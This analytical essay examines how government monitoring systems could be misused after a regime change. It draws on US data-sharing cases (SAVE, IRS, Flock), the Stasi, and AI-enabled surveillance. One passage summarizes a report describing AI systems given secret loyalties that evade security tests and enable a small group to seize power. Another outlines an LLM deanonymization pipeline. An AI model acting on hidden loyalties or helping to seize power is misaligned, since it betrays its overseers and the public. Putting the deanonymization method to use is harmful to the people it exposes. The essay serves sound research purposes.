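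The government's legal argument depends on a 1996 statute that requires the immigration authorities to answer when a state asks about someone's citizenship and forbids other officials to restrict the exchange of such information, "notwithstanding" any other law. The Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026) argues that this wording overrides limits in the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act. It also points out that SAVE never declares anyone a noncitizen and that the states decide who stays on the voter rolls.

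Judge Sparkle Sooknanan rejected this reading on 22 June 2026 and set aside the new system, about 13 months after its launch. DHS switched it off, but a federal judge in Florida then ordered the department to restore some features for four states that had been promised access in a settlement. For a while, the system worked only in those states. On 4 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one not to suspend Sooknanan's ruling, partly because the government had raised its main arguments too late.

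The Supreme Court reversed that outcome later in the month. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that the majority did so because Sooknanan's order had also stopped the individual checks that federal law allows shortly before an election. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing for the three dissenters, objected that the majority had ignored the risk to recently naturalized citizens. The decision lets SAVE run while the appeal continues and lets the administration use it to compile lists of adult citizens in each state, another purpose well beyond the one Congress had in mind in 1986.

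### Police searches of licence plate data

Flock Safety sells licence plate readers to police departments, businesses and neighbourhood associations. It has marketed them mainly to small towns as a way to solve carjackings or find missing people. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* revealed in May 2025 that local police were also searching the network on ICE's behalf. According to Reason, records from the police in Danville, Illinois, showed more than 4,000 immigration-related searches by departments around the country between June 2024 and early May 2025. Illinois law forbids using plate data for that purpose. More than half of that period fell before Trump took office, so the practice may not have begun with his administration.

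The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE accessing Flock automated license plate reader cameras via local law enforcement* includes work by University of Washington researchers, who describe three ways federal agents get license plate data from local departments. Some departments shared their data directly with the Border Patrol, which the researchers call "front door" access. The Border Patrol also had "back door" access to data from at least ten departments that had never explicitly agreed to it. With "side door" access, a local officer runs a search for a federal colleague who has no account.

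Police can also help ICE without running any search. When a Flock camera photographs a plate on a hotlist, it alerts officers. Federal authorities distribute hotlists, including one of people wanted for immigration violations. EFF found in June 2026 that police in Sparks, Nevada, used this list, even though their public website named immigration enforcement as a prohibited use.

Much of this cooperation is legal. Flock bars ICE from buying access, but ICE has signed cooperation agreements with police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions (Washington Examiner, *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants*, 2026). *Understanding ICE Surveillance* (2026), from the University of Michigan's Ford School, says ICE had recently contracted with Flock directly. Flock denies having any contract with DHS. The denial seems more likely to be right, because ICE would have little reason to go through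 local police if it could log in directly.

Officers must enter a reason for each search, but the system does little to check it. *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), who has seen entries such as "investigation", "hehehe" and "LOL". An auditor who reads "investigation" cannot tell whether the officer was looking for a stolen car or an undocumented family.

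Immigration enforcement is only one of the new uses. The ACLU of Maine reports that a Texas officer searched Flock's whole network for a woman who had given herself an abortion, and police elsewhere have used Flock to look for protesters and known activist groups (EFF's *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network to Surveil Protesters*). According to Stanley, Richmond police had agreed to share license plate readings with the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, but cut off the bureau's access when they learned it was running immigration searches without telling them.

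The fight over Flock has taken place largely in city councils. In Arizona, Flagstaff voted unanimously to cancel its contract in December 2025, and Chandler announced in August 2026 that it would stop using the cameras (ACLU 2026). Many police forces want to keep them because they help solve crimes. The network remains very large despite the cancellations; Wilkins put it at well over 100,000 cameras in late November. Each city controls only its own cameras, so Flock's case counts against the hope that dispersed ownership will prevent misuse.

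### Two readings of the American record

Supporters of the administration can make a strong case that this is an elected government enforcing the law. Voters chose a president who had promised mass deportations. Congress wrote the tax exception and the 1996 duty to answer states, and federal law separately requires states to keep accurate voter rolls. States were also demanding a better SAVE before Trump returned to office. Florida and Texas sued in October 2024 because the old version could not answer most of their queries, and three other states later joined Florida's suit.

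When courts ruled against the administration, it switched SAVE off and paused its use of the states' Medicaid data. It also won some of the disputes, before judges who had no obvious reason to favour it. It is reasonable for one agency to check another's files before paying a benefit, and agencies used to do so less often than most taxpayers would probably expect.

Critics see legal barriers between government databases falling without a coup. The administration started this sharing without a new statute, using executive orders, a memorandum between two agencies and public notices, and the courts ruled later. By the time a judge blocked the tax exchange in November 2025, the IRS had already sent the addresses. States had run tens of millions of voters through SAVE before Judge Sooknanan ruled, writing that the government had "knowingly trampled on the privacy rights of American citizens".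 In the tax case, the D.C. Circuit remarked that unlawful disclosures would be hard or impossible to remedy.

Senior IRS officials left over the agreement, much as the Census Bureau's director retired under pressure in 1941 after defending census confidentiality. On this reading, the present government's motives hardly matter, because the next president will inherit the links between the databases and staff who know how to use them.

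The two sides mostly agree on what happened but disagree about which events matter most. Supporters point to the limits that courts imposed and the government accepted, while critics point to how much data was transferred before those limits. A clearer test would be whether officials obey a final ruling that they badly want to ignore. None of these cases has yet provided that test, because the tax and Medicaid orders are preliminary and the SAVE judgment is still on appeal.

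### Watching a system while it is in use

Historians needed more than 60 years to prove that the Census Bureau had handed over names in 1943. The IRS admitted its mistaken disclosures within a year of signing the agreement, because taxpayers' groups and others had sued. Current cases also include systems that officials stopped in time, such as SlimmeCheck, which would be unlikely to appear in a history of disasters.

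The American cases also suggest which barriers are hardest to get past. The tax code, which carries criminal penalties for staff, has been the most effective, though only after it had failed tens of thousands of times. The Medicaid policy partly gave way once the agencies had published their notices. An ICE agent could get around Flock's ban on the agency just by asking a local officer. Four cases from one country are too few to establish a rule, and this ranking could change if the Supreme Court takes up the tax dispute.

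The effects on people are much less clear than the movement of data. The court rulings and press reports do not show how many people ICE arrested using an address from the IRS, or how many eligible voters gave up after a letter asked them to prove their citizenship. Much of the evidence comes from the parties to lawsuits, who choose what to show a judge.

Countries also differ in how much anyone can learn about how governments use these systems. Researchers can cite about 42,695 unlawful disclosures by the IRS because a court examined the agency's conduct. The figure for detentions through Sfera is only 141 because outsiders had to piece the cases together. Russia's police are exempt from the limits in the biometric law and have had no comparable reason to count these detentions.

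## How AI changes what a captured monitoring system can do

AI reduces the number of people a regime needs to run a monitoring system. It can also make old data more revealing than it was when officials collected it. But a successor regime could do a great deal of harm even without AI, which plays no part in much of the recent data sharing in the United States, including SAVE's matching of voters.

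### The cost of reading everything

The Stasi never had enough people to read and listen to everything it could intercept, although it was enormous for the size of the country. According to BStU, the agency that kept the Stasi's files after reunification, the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers in 1988. That was about one employee or informer for every 57 of East Germany's 16 million people.

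The number of informers depends on whom one counts. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives an earlier estimate of 174,000, and Lichter and colleagues used 142,000. Münkel's *Staatssicherheit* (2015), an essay collection by Stasi historians, reports that about 30,000 of the informers lent the Stasi a flat, a telephone or a letterbox. Fewer than 4,000 informers were assigned to infiltrate groups the Stasi considered hostile.

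Opening mail took the Stasi a lot of work. According to Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online collection, officers in postal uniforms worked in concealed rooms at East Germany's 15 sorting offices, where they compared envelopes with boards of wanted names and addresses. Couriers took the letters they picked out to Stasi buildings, where staff steamed them open, copied them and usually sent them on within 12 hours. The mail departments had 2,192 officers in October 1989.

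According to a thesis written inside the Stasi, one evaluator could read about 800 letters a day. Arno Polzin, a contributor to Münkel's book, doubts that anyone could keep this up, because the handwriting varied and the list of things to look for kept growing. By the late 1980s the Stasi had the equipment to listen to at most 4,000 domestic telephone calls at once, but far too few people to evaluate them.

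If each person in a country of 50 million writes 2,000 words a day in messages, emails and posts, together they produce 100 billion words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the state would need about 833,000 readers on duty every day to read everything. For comparison, if the country's secret police had as many employees and informers per resident as East Germany's Stasi, they would number about 875,000.

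Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 100 billion English words come to roughly 130 billion tokens. *AI in an iron grip*, an investigation by the Russian exile outlet The Insider, gives token costs of $4.40 for Chinese models and $25 for American ones. It does not state the unit, but vendors normally quote prices per million tokens. Assuming that unit, reading the whole country's writing would cost about $572,000 a day with Chinese models and $3.25 million with American ones. The Chinese models would cost 69 cents a day for each human reader they replace, or about $4 a year for each resident.

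The real cost would probably be lower, because the two prices appear to be for text that a model writes, and vendors usually charge several times less for text that it reads. An agency could also use a small, cheap program to pass on only the messages that looked interesting. However, the estimate leaves out the cost of obtaining the text. Many messaging apps encrypt messages so that only the sender's and recipient's phones can decrypt them, and a regime would have to break into the phones or force the companies to change their apps.

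Some governments already use AI to replace this kind of labour. The Insider reports that software now transcribes telephone calls intercepted by SORM, the Russian security service's system for recording calls and internet use. In China, technology companies employed thousands of people to catch what simple word filters missed. For example, users wrote "river crab" to refer to censorship, because it sounds like the Chinese for "harmonization", a common euphemism for censorship. Newer models can recognize such puns, as well as sarcasm and upside-down text in blurry pictures, so the companies need people mainly to supervise the models and decide the hardest political cases.

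Other projects have gone badly. In May 2026 only about 7% of Russia's 15 million video cameras were connected to AI. The Russian security service also ordered a program called "Spider" to scan the news, identify activists and forecast protests. The contractor, which had won large state contracts through its ties to former officials, could not make it work, and duty officers kept writing their daily summaries with their existing tools. A successor regime that inherits a working system avoids these problems because the previous government has already found competent contractors and fixed the faults.

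### New software for old recordings

When a state keeps raw recordings, it can analyze them again with each new program. Software from 2026 may recognize a face that was too blurred for software from 2020, and a computer can now transcribe recorded calls that nobody had time to listen to. This requires the recordings themselves, because a file of the old software's conclusions, such as a list of matched names, leaves new software little to analyze.

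According to The Insider, Belarus's security services ran neural networks over video and photo archives of the mass protests of 2020 and 2021 and identified people in blurred shots or with partly covered faces. Police have searched homes and jailed people years after they marched. The Insider does not report how many people the software identified, and officers may have found some of the protesters through informers or seized phones. But even a modest success rate would be serious, because the protesters had covered their faces to defeat the cameras of the time.

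In Belarus, the same ruler was in power when police filmed the marches and when they went back to the footage, so it is not a case of capture. After a capture, the new government might inherit recordings that an earlier government made of a lawful demonstration to manage the crowd. The legislature that approved the cameras would have judged them by what software could do that year, and could not have known what a later government would be able to extract from the same footage. A privacy review that was accurate at the time may therefore become badly out of date without anyone changing the system.

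### Traits that nobody recorded

In 1941 the Germans could not learn enough about people's grandparents from the Dutch population register, so they ordered people to supply the information. An AI model can sometimes estimate a missing fact instead. Officials can train a risk-scoring model on people whose religion or politics they already know, then use it to score everyone else based on their surnames, purchases, friends and addresses. A general language model can also make such estimates from someone's writing without special training, because it has already learned how people of different backgrounds tend to write and what they mention.

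*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen and Carlini, 2026) provides some evidence of the second method. The system it describes first reads what someone has posted under a pseudonym and extracts any details that might help identify them. Lermen and Carlini tested whether the whole system found the right person, not how often it guessed a particular trait correctly, and political loyalty may be much harder to detect than a profession or a home town. The Insider reports that Turkey's government is developing an AI service to pick out people who may have links to terrorist organizations. Lawyers there fear that it will lead to mass accusations without real evidence, since the country's terrorism laws are vague.

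An inferred trait can harm someone even if it is wrong. The Venezuelan officials who used Maisanta relied on signatures, and an employee who had never signed could point to the list. A disloyalty score of 0.87 is much harder to disprove, and a regime could define anyone with a high score as disloyal instead of treating the score as a guess.

Inference also makes it harder to decide which records are sensitive. Even if a register doesn't list religion, officials can infer it by combining the register with records of school meals and charitable donations.

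### Linking files without a shared number

Linking records from two files usually requires something that appears in both, such as an identity number or a name with a date of birth. The Stasi's mail officers linked records by hand. They kept an alphabetical card index of who wrote to whom and added missing details from the police register of residents (Stasi-Mediathek). A letter with no return address and unfamiliar handwriting was hard to file.

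Lermen and Carlini show that language models can link two sets of ordinary writing that share no names or numbers. Their system extracts the identifying details from each profile and turns them into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then quickly searches the other database for the few profiles with the closest embeddings, and a language model compares these candidates in detail and rejects those that don't fit. The search makes the method practical on a large scale, because comparing every profile in one database of ten million with every profile in another of the same size would take 100 trillion comparisons, far too many for a language model to make.

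The researchers tested the method in three ways. They linked users of Hacker News, a technology forum, to their real-name LinkedIn profiles. They matched users across film discussion groups on Reddit. They also split individual users' Reddit histories into earlier and later halves and checked whether the system could match them. In a separate test, an AI agent with full internet access re-identified forum users and anonymous interview subjects with high precision, a task that would take a human investigator hours. Earlier work, such as a well-known attack on film ratings published by Netflix, had needed structured data.

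These tests may make the task look easier than it would be for a secret police force. The researchers knew the right answers for the Hacker News users because those users' profiles referred to other platforms, and people who leave such references are probably less careful than dissidents. The two halves of a Reddit user's history also come from the same site and follow its conventions. A police force would search a larger pool with more near matches, and a wrong link could put a stranger's words in someone's file. Even so, the results undermine the assumption that officials can make a database safe to share by deleting names and numbers.

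Photographs can also be used to identify people. According to The Insider, Turkish security services identified and detained about 2,000 protesters and journalists during the protests over the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu. They did so by comparing street camera footage with photographs that the protesters had posted on social media for their friends.

### Fewer people who can refuse

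*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that even dictators have depended on soldiers to carry out orders and civil servants to run the offices. Someone who wants to seize power must therefore win over many of these people, or at least keep them from resisting. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader could replace them with systems loyal only to that leader. A very small group might then take over even an established democracy.

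The report describes two further routes to seizing power. People who build AI systems, such as military robots, could give them secret loyalties that go undetected in security tests and take effect later. A few officials or company leaders could also gain exclusive access to AI far better than humans at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. Both scenarios assume AI that is more capable than people across most kinds of work. AI could replace monitoring staff sooner, because reading, sorting and matching are among the easiest official jobs to automate.

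Compiling the Dutch address lists of 1942 required provincial commissioners, mayors and clerks, any of whom could have delayed the work, made deliberate mistakes or warned a neighbour. With a linked national database and a language model, one official could produce similar lists in an afternoon.

Tammes found no Dutch municipality that sabotaged the registration, however, and neither Lentz nor Capt needed much persuading. Since officials rarely refused, a regime that no longer needs them may gain less than Davidson and colleagues' argument suggests. Replacing officials might matter more because it reduces leaks. The plan to arrest Denmark's Jews failed largely because word got out, and when fewer people know about a plan, fewer can warn its targets.

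Iran has automated an unusually large share of the steps from observation to punishment. The Insider describes cameras that find women without headscarves and compare their faces with the national passport database. The system then issues fines, blocks bank accounts and sends court summonses with no police officer directly involved, so no officer can choose to ignore a violation.

But many Iranian women kept appearing in public without headscarves. When huge protests broke out in January 2026, the government put them down with live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000, according to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026). The regime could use cameras to fine people, but it still needed men willing to shoot to stop the protests.

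East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, gave way in 1989, when its officers were unwilling to defend the regime. Although heavily armed, they protected neither the Wall nor their own offices. Jens Gieseke, in a volume edited by Münkel, traces this to years of growing frustration and doubt in the ranks. Software that read every letter would not have removed that discontent, but it would have let the Stasi employ far fewer people, choose them more carefully for loyalty and pay them better.

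A small staff also creates a weakness, because each administrator can do more damage. Edward Snowden, for example, was a single contractor when he leaked the NSA's classified files. A regime that depends on 50 engineers has to trust every one of them, and they are harder to replace than 50 people who open mail.

### Looking for 5,000 organizers among 50 million people

A machine that reads everything is useful to a regime only if it can identify the people the regime should worry about. Suppose that 5,000 people in a country of 50 million, or one in 10,000, are organizing resistance, and that a detector flags 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

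Suppose police use a detector with a 1% error rate to look for 5,000 organizers in a population of 50 million. It finds 4,950 organizers and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 49,995,000 people, or 499,950, so the police get a list of about 505,000 names, of which only about 1% are organizers. This happens even when the detector works as intended, because innocent people outnumber organizers so heavily that a small error rate among them produces most of the list.

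Now suppose the police put everyone on the list through another check of the same accuracy. If its mistakes are independent of the original detector's, it clears 99% of the innocent people and keeps 99% of the organizers. About 9,900 people remain on the list, and roughly half are organizers.

| Checks | Organizers flagged | Other people flagged | Organizers' share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
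| One | 4,950 | 499,950 | 1% |
| Two, fully independent | About 4,900 | About 5,000 | About 50% |
| Two, where a fifth of the false alarms fool both | About 4,900 | About 104,000 | 4.5% |

The last row is more realistic than the one above it because two programs that read the same messages tend to make the same mistakes. A journalist who interviews organizers and an organizer's sister both talk to the same people as the organizers, go to the same places and use the same words, so a different model with the same evidence will not clear them. An officer who reviews the file by hand is not fully independent either, since he knows the computer flagged the person and may get into trouble for letting an organizer go.

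A list of 505,000 people still leaves the police with far fewer people to search than before, and it includes nearly all the organizers. Officials could not arrest half a million people at once, but they could stop them from buying train tickets before a planned march or bar them from public jobs. Innocent people on the list suffer most of the harm. If the ruler wants everyone to be afraid, punishing some people at random may even help, although people also learn that obedience won't protect them.

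The numbers also change if the police start with a shorter list. If the regime has inherited the names of 100,000 opposition party members, including 3,000 of the organizers, the same 99% detector would flag 2,970 organizers and 970 other members, so about three out of four flagged names would be correct. This search would miss the 2,000 organizers outside the party. A captured democracy is likely to have many such lists, because its citizens have joined parties, signed petitions and registered demonstrations without fear.

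### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian make a general argument against AI-powered repression in the *Journal of Democracy*, based on the trade-off between missed opponents and false alarms. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold, a score above which it flags a person. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also punishes more innocent people, which creates anger and gives the police more alerts than they can handle. A high threshold avoids these problems but misses more opponents. They call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and say that better AI can shift the trade-off but not remove it. They expect regimes to tighten controls, provoke a backlash and then abruptly loosen the controls.

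China's pandemic health code was an app that gave each person a green, yellow or red status. A red code could keep someone at home, often with no clear explanation or workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. Anger at pandemic restrictions grew until protests broke out in several cities that November, and the government dropped most of the rules in December.

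The Henan case is good evidence of how easily officials can repurpose a system, but weaker evidence of a calibration problem. Officials knew they were stopping bank customers, and the software had not mistaken those customers for infected people. The government also had other reasons to end its pandemic policy, including economic strain, which Anastasopoulos and Lian mention. None of this shows what happens when a regime sets the threshold of a system that looks for dissidents.

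The claim that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events is true of the base rate but not of the error rate. If the detector wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000 instead of one in 100, a single check would produce a list that was about half organizers. Whether any model could be that accurate depends on what the data contain. Two people may have the same friends, read the same things and walk the same streets, though only one will call a meeting next week. If she has not yet decided to call it, no message will reveal that she will, and a better model would not help.

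They also argue that if officers must review every alert, the alerts pile up and the system loses its speed. Better models weaken this objection, because a language model can read a flagged person's whole file and draft a summary in seconds, so an officer can get through far more cases. The officer may also end up approving cases with little scrutiny, as reportedly happened with Lavender's 20-second checks.

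People also adapt to monitoring. They use coded words, leave their phones at home, wear masks or talk in person, so a model trained on last year's behaviour becomes less accurate. Newer software can counter some of these methods. It can interpret puns that used to require a human censor. The Chinese company Watrix sells software that identifies people by the way they walk, at up to 50 metres and from behind, with a reported accuracy of more than 90%. This may work on people wearing masks, but it would produce a great many errors in a city of millions. In 2022 Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which left no text to filter, but The Insider says cameras can now send an alert when somebody unfolds a banner, before anyone has read it. Models cannot monitor a conversation in a field with no phones present, though people who have to organize that way will do it much more slowly.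 Adapting also does not protect people from a search of recordings made before they changed their behaviour.

The objection about manipulated metrics is probably the strongest. Local officials report what their superiors want to hear, hiding unrest when the central government wants stability and exaggerating threats when it wants vigilance. Companies also oversell their products. A model trained on local arrest records learns whom officials arrested, not who was dangerous. A central government could avoid some of this distortion by having a model analyze raw messages and camera feeds directly. But if people are afraid to speak openly even in private, the raw data are misleading too, and leaders may mistake silence for support.

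Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can strengthen a regime in some settings. It can confirm the identity of someone the state already suspects, filter predictable content and sort leads for human staff. They regard these tasks as different in kind from picking dangerous strangers out of a whole population. The distinction is sound but offers limited reassurance about capture, because historical regimes with inherited records mostly targeted people in categories they had already chosen, such as Jews, Tutsi, former soldiers and petition signers. A regime can do this without predicting anyone's behaviour if it knows who belongs to the category and where they live, and AI is increasingly good at working that out.

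### Whether AI favours autocracies

*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), notes that protest in China has not died out. The China Dissent Monitor, which counts protests, has recorded more of them even as digital surveillance has grown. Most protests are about unpaid wages, seized land, pollution or corruption, and software that deletes complaints does not fix these problems. Censorship and surveillance can also reduce trust in the government, and research links lower trust to more protest.

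This does not contradict the finding in *AI-tocracy* that unrest fell where police had bought more face recognition. Protest could rise nationally because more people had grievances and still rise less in the cities with the most software. Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge that surveillance may be suppressing some protests. The number of protests is also a poor measure of how much they threaten the government. A regime can tolerate a thousand separate wage disputes if workers in one city don't join up with workers in other cities, and preventing that is a large part of monitoring's purpose.

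Their other main argument, which The Diplomat also made, is that the Chinese system depends on neighbourhood committees and local officials, which a government does not get by buying the cameras. Better models only partly weaken this objection. They can take over much of the watching and record keeping, but a local official who knows a family can also threaten it, offer it a job or settle its dispute with the landlord.

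Carrozza and colleagues think AI does less for established autocracies than many people fear, and more for governments that are still becoming autocratic. China took decades to build its system, but another government can now buy the main components ready-made. They name Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia among the democratic or partly democratic countries interested in such tools. They add that a face recognition network is hard to remove once it is connected to the national identity database, even after the government that bought it leaves office.

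## Whether a trustworthy government should build monitoring it may later lose control of

If a government never builds a monitoring system, a later dictator cannot take it over. But the government also gives up the system's benefits, which some philosophers think could one day include saving civilization.

### The case for building

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. The inventions drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilization that invents it.

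Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If bombs were easy to build, the threat of punishment would not deter everyone, because a few people would destroy a city even if they died doing it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do this, which would mean more than 50 people in a country of 50 million. To survive, states would have to watch everyone closely enough to catch anyone who started preparing an attack.

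Bostrom imagines a system in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends suspicious footage to an officer, who can ask for an explanation or send the police. Monitoring everyone would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of the world's GDP in total. Bostrom thinks the system would plausibly save money, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

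Most governments have more ordinary reasons to monitor people, such as finding stolen cars or missing people and stopping bombings. The benefits depend on whether the monitoring works. Bostrom assumes that it does when he describes its savings, but the study of 11 African governments found little evidence that their cameras reduced crime.

Bostrom calls it an open question whether a black ball exists, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none does. Huemer (2020) goes further, arguing that technology keeps getting more powerful and that what makes it useful also makes it dangerous, so eventually one person could cheaply destroy everything. But more powerful technology also produces better defences. In the comments under *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an online essay about Bostrom's paper, its author argued that very good vaccines or protective equipment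 could stop an engineered disease without mass surveillance.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls the opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis" and explains why experience cannot settle which is right. Nobody on a planet with magnesium dust everywhere and a carbon dioxide atmosphere would see a fire until someone learned enough chemistry to start one, and that fire would burn everything.

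Bostrom thinks that waiting until a black ball appears could be too late, because a system like his would take many years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. He suggests that a state could build the system in advance and keep it mostly switched off. He concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and would carry a risk even if nobody intends to use it. However, building it carefully in calm times might keep a government from building a worse one during a crisis.

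The history of the American census gives that last argument some support. Congress did not weaken census confidentiality in 1940 or 1941, but did so within four months of Pearl Harbor. The episode also shows that lawmakers in a panic can remove safeguards written in calmer times, and Bostrom's careful project would depend on such safeguards.

Bostrom told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The paper leaves out most of the disadvantages and gives no overall verdict. He also suggests starting with narrower measures, such as monitoring staff in certain biology laboratories and having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order. These would cover only a small part of the population, so a successor regime would inherit much less monitoring infrastructure.

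### The case against building

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, the economist Bryan Caplan considered the worst outcome of capture, a totalitarian government that never ends. The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last very long, but he thinks they could have. Hitler lost power only through military defeat. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and then their successors relaxed the system.

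Caplan concludes that succession was the weak point. Later leaders could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. He therefore worries most about a world government, which would leave no freer country for comparison, and about technologies, such as brain scans and genetic screening, that could keep reformers from reaching the top. He also worries about life extension, which could let a dictator rule so long that successions become rare.

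He worries much less about surveillance. He writes that better surveillance would make it easier to root out dissent but is "unlikely to make totalitarianism last ...", because these regimes were already stable while their leaders stayed committed. Cameras would not expose party officials who secretly had doubts.

Language models may weaken this argument a little, since they can infer some of what people think from what those people have written over the years. A regime could use such models to screen officials before promoting them. But an ambitious official who doubts the regime has a strong reason to keep those doubts out of writing.

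Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if only one is left. He admits that this involves guesswork, and wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the risk. His chapter therefore gives little support to the claim that a national monitoring system would make tyranny permanent. But a regime can do enormous harm without being permanent, as Hitler's did in less than 13 years.

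Caplan is also wary of reasoning like Bostrom's, because he thinks the risk of totalitarianism rises when large movements believe that only great sacrifices can avert a grave danger. He accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action. He and Bostrom therefore differ mainly over how seriously to take warnings of doom.

Other critics worry that monitoring systems may outlast the people who built them. Julian Sanchez, a writer on surveillance whom Bostrom quotes, imagines cameras in every home that officials switch on only with a warrant and use scrupulously for years. He argues that such a system would be hard to dismantle, and too powerful if control passed to people who would misuse it out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement.

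A government deciding whether to build monitoring needs to consider how likely misuse is and how bad it would be. Misuse is not certain, although some people say that any capability, once built, will be used. Steven Feldstein, quoted in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), says that even democracies with robust oversight frequently fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programs, but that doesn't mean they always fail. Amsterdam dropped SlimmeCheck, and published cases may overrepresent abuse because researchers have less reason to write about a database that nobody abused.

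Monitoring can also do harm without capture. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* (2018) that people under surveillance censor themselves and conform, which slows social progress.

Ćirković adds in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the number of people who want mass destruction can change. He thinks totalitarianism radicalizes some people, so expanding surveillance could add to the threat it is meant to stop. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards beat her father to death. The mechanism is plausible, but a fictional example is not evidence of how common it is.

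### Could AI make monitoring less intrusive?

Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, argued in a 2018 talk that people focus too much on how much privacy to trade for security. He would rather look for technology that reduces the trade-off. For example, a police officer who searches a bag for a bomb sees everything else in it. If a trained dog that never made mistakes sniffed the bag instead, the officer would learn only whether it contained a bomb.

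Garfinkel thinks AI could screen data much as a sniffer dog screens bags, by examining records and showing an officer only the few that matter. It could also blur the faces of bystanders and keep a reliable log of every search. It would be less likely than people to commit certain abuses. For example, some NSA employees used to look up their partners and former partners, often enough that the agency called it "LoveInt".

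Police sometimes don't need to collect the data. Suppose someone robs three banks and the police want to know which phones were near all three. Traditionally, they would collect tens of thousands of people's records from the cell towers and look for numbers that appear in all three sets. With secure multiparty computation, the organizations holding the records can run the search together on encrypted data. The police receive only the numbers that match, perhaps one or two.

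This would leave a successor regime with far fewer records, but it would do much less to stop officials from using the system for other purposes. If they searched using the towers near three protests instead of three banks, they would get a short, accurate list of regular protesters. The encryption would hide everything except that list, which is what the regime wants. Search logs would record the abuse, but they help only if someone outside the regime can read them and act. Voters may also accept less intrusive monitoring more readily, so a country could end up building more of it.

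### A simple decision model

Suppose a monitoring system provides a benefit *B* each year, after subtracting its running costs and the harm from the self-censorship it causes. Let *p* be the chance of capture in a given year, and *H* the extra harm a successor regime could do because it had the system.

The chance of getting through one year without a capture is 1 − *p*, so the chance of at least one capture in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, the chance of getting through 30 years is 0.99^30, or about 74%. The chance of capture is therefore about 26%. On this model, the government should build the system if

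*n* × *B* > [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*] × *H*.

| Yearly chance of capture | Chance over 30 years | Extra harm that would cancel out 30 years of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | About 1,000 times the yearly benefit |
| 1% | 26% | About 115 times |
| 3% | 60% | About 50 times |

These numbers are illustrative. A real country's chance of capture changes from year to year, and V-Dem's count of countries growing more autocratic is not a count of captures.

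Suppose the system saves 50 lives a year, or 1,500 over 30 years, and has a 1% chance of capture each year. Its expected harm would equal its benefit if capture led to about 5,800 extra deaths under a successor regime. The Germans murdered about 102,000 Jews from the Netherlands. If the address register they inherited accounted for more than about 6% of those deaths, a system that would do similar harm if captured could be expected to do more harm than good. The studies of Dutch registration are too weak to show whether the share was above or below 6%.

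The formula slightly overstates the benefit because it includes years after a capture, when the good has stopped. If one counts only the years before a capture, the expected benefit falls from 30 years' worth to about 26, and the break-even harm becomes 100 times the yearly benefit. That multiple is the same for any planned length, because each year brings the same benefit and the same 1% risk. Planning to run a system for ten years instead of 30 therefore doesn't make it worth building if it wasn't already. A shorter plan does help if the system does most of its good early, or if the possible harm grows as records accumulate.

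The possibility of a black ball could outweigh all of this. If the system had a one in 10,000 chance each year of preventing an attack that would kill ten million people, it would save an average of 1,000 lives a year, 20 times as many as in the example. But nobody knows whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in ten million, which would lower the average to one life a year.

### If a captured state could build the system anyway

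A dictator who wants surveillance may build it whatever earlier governments did. The writer David Brin argues in IEET's *Can We Save Freedom by Hiding?* that ordinary citizens might obey a ban on surveillance, but that elites have never let anyone stop them from watching. He prefers to let citizens point cameras at the police. His rule has had at least temporary exceptions, since the Census Bureau repeatedly refused J. Edgar Hoover's requests for individual census returns.

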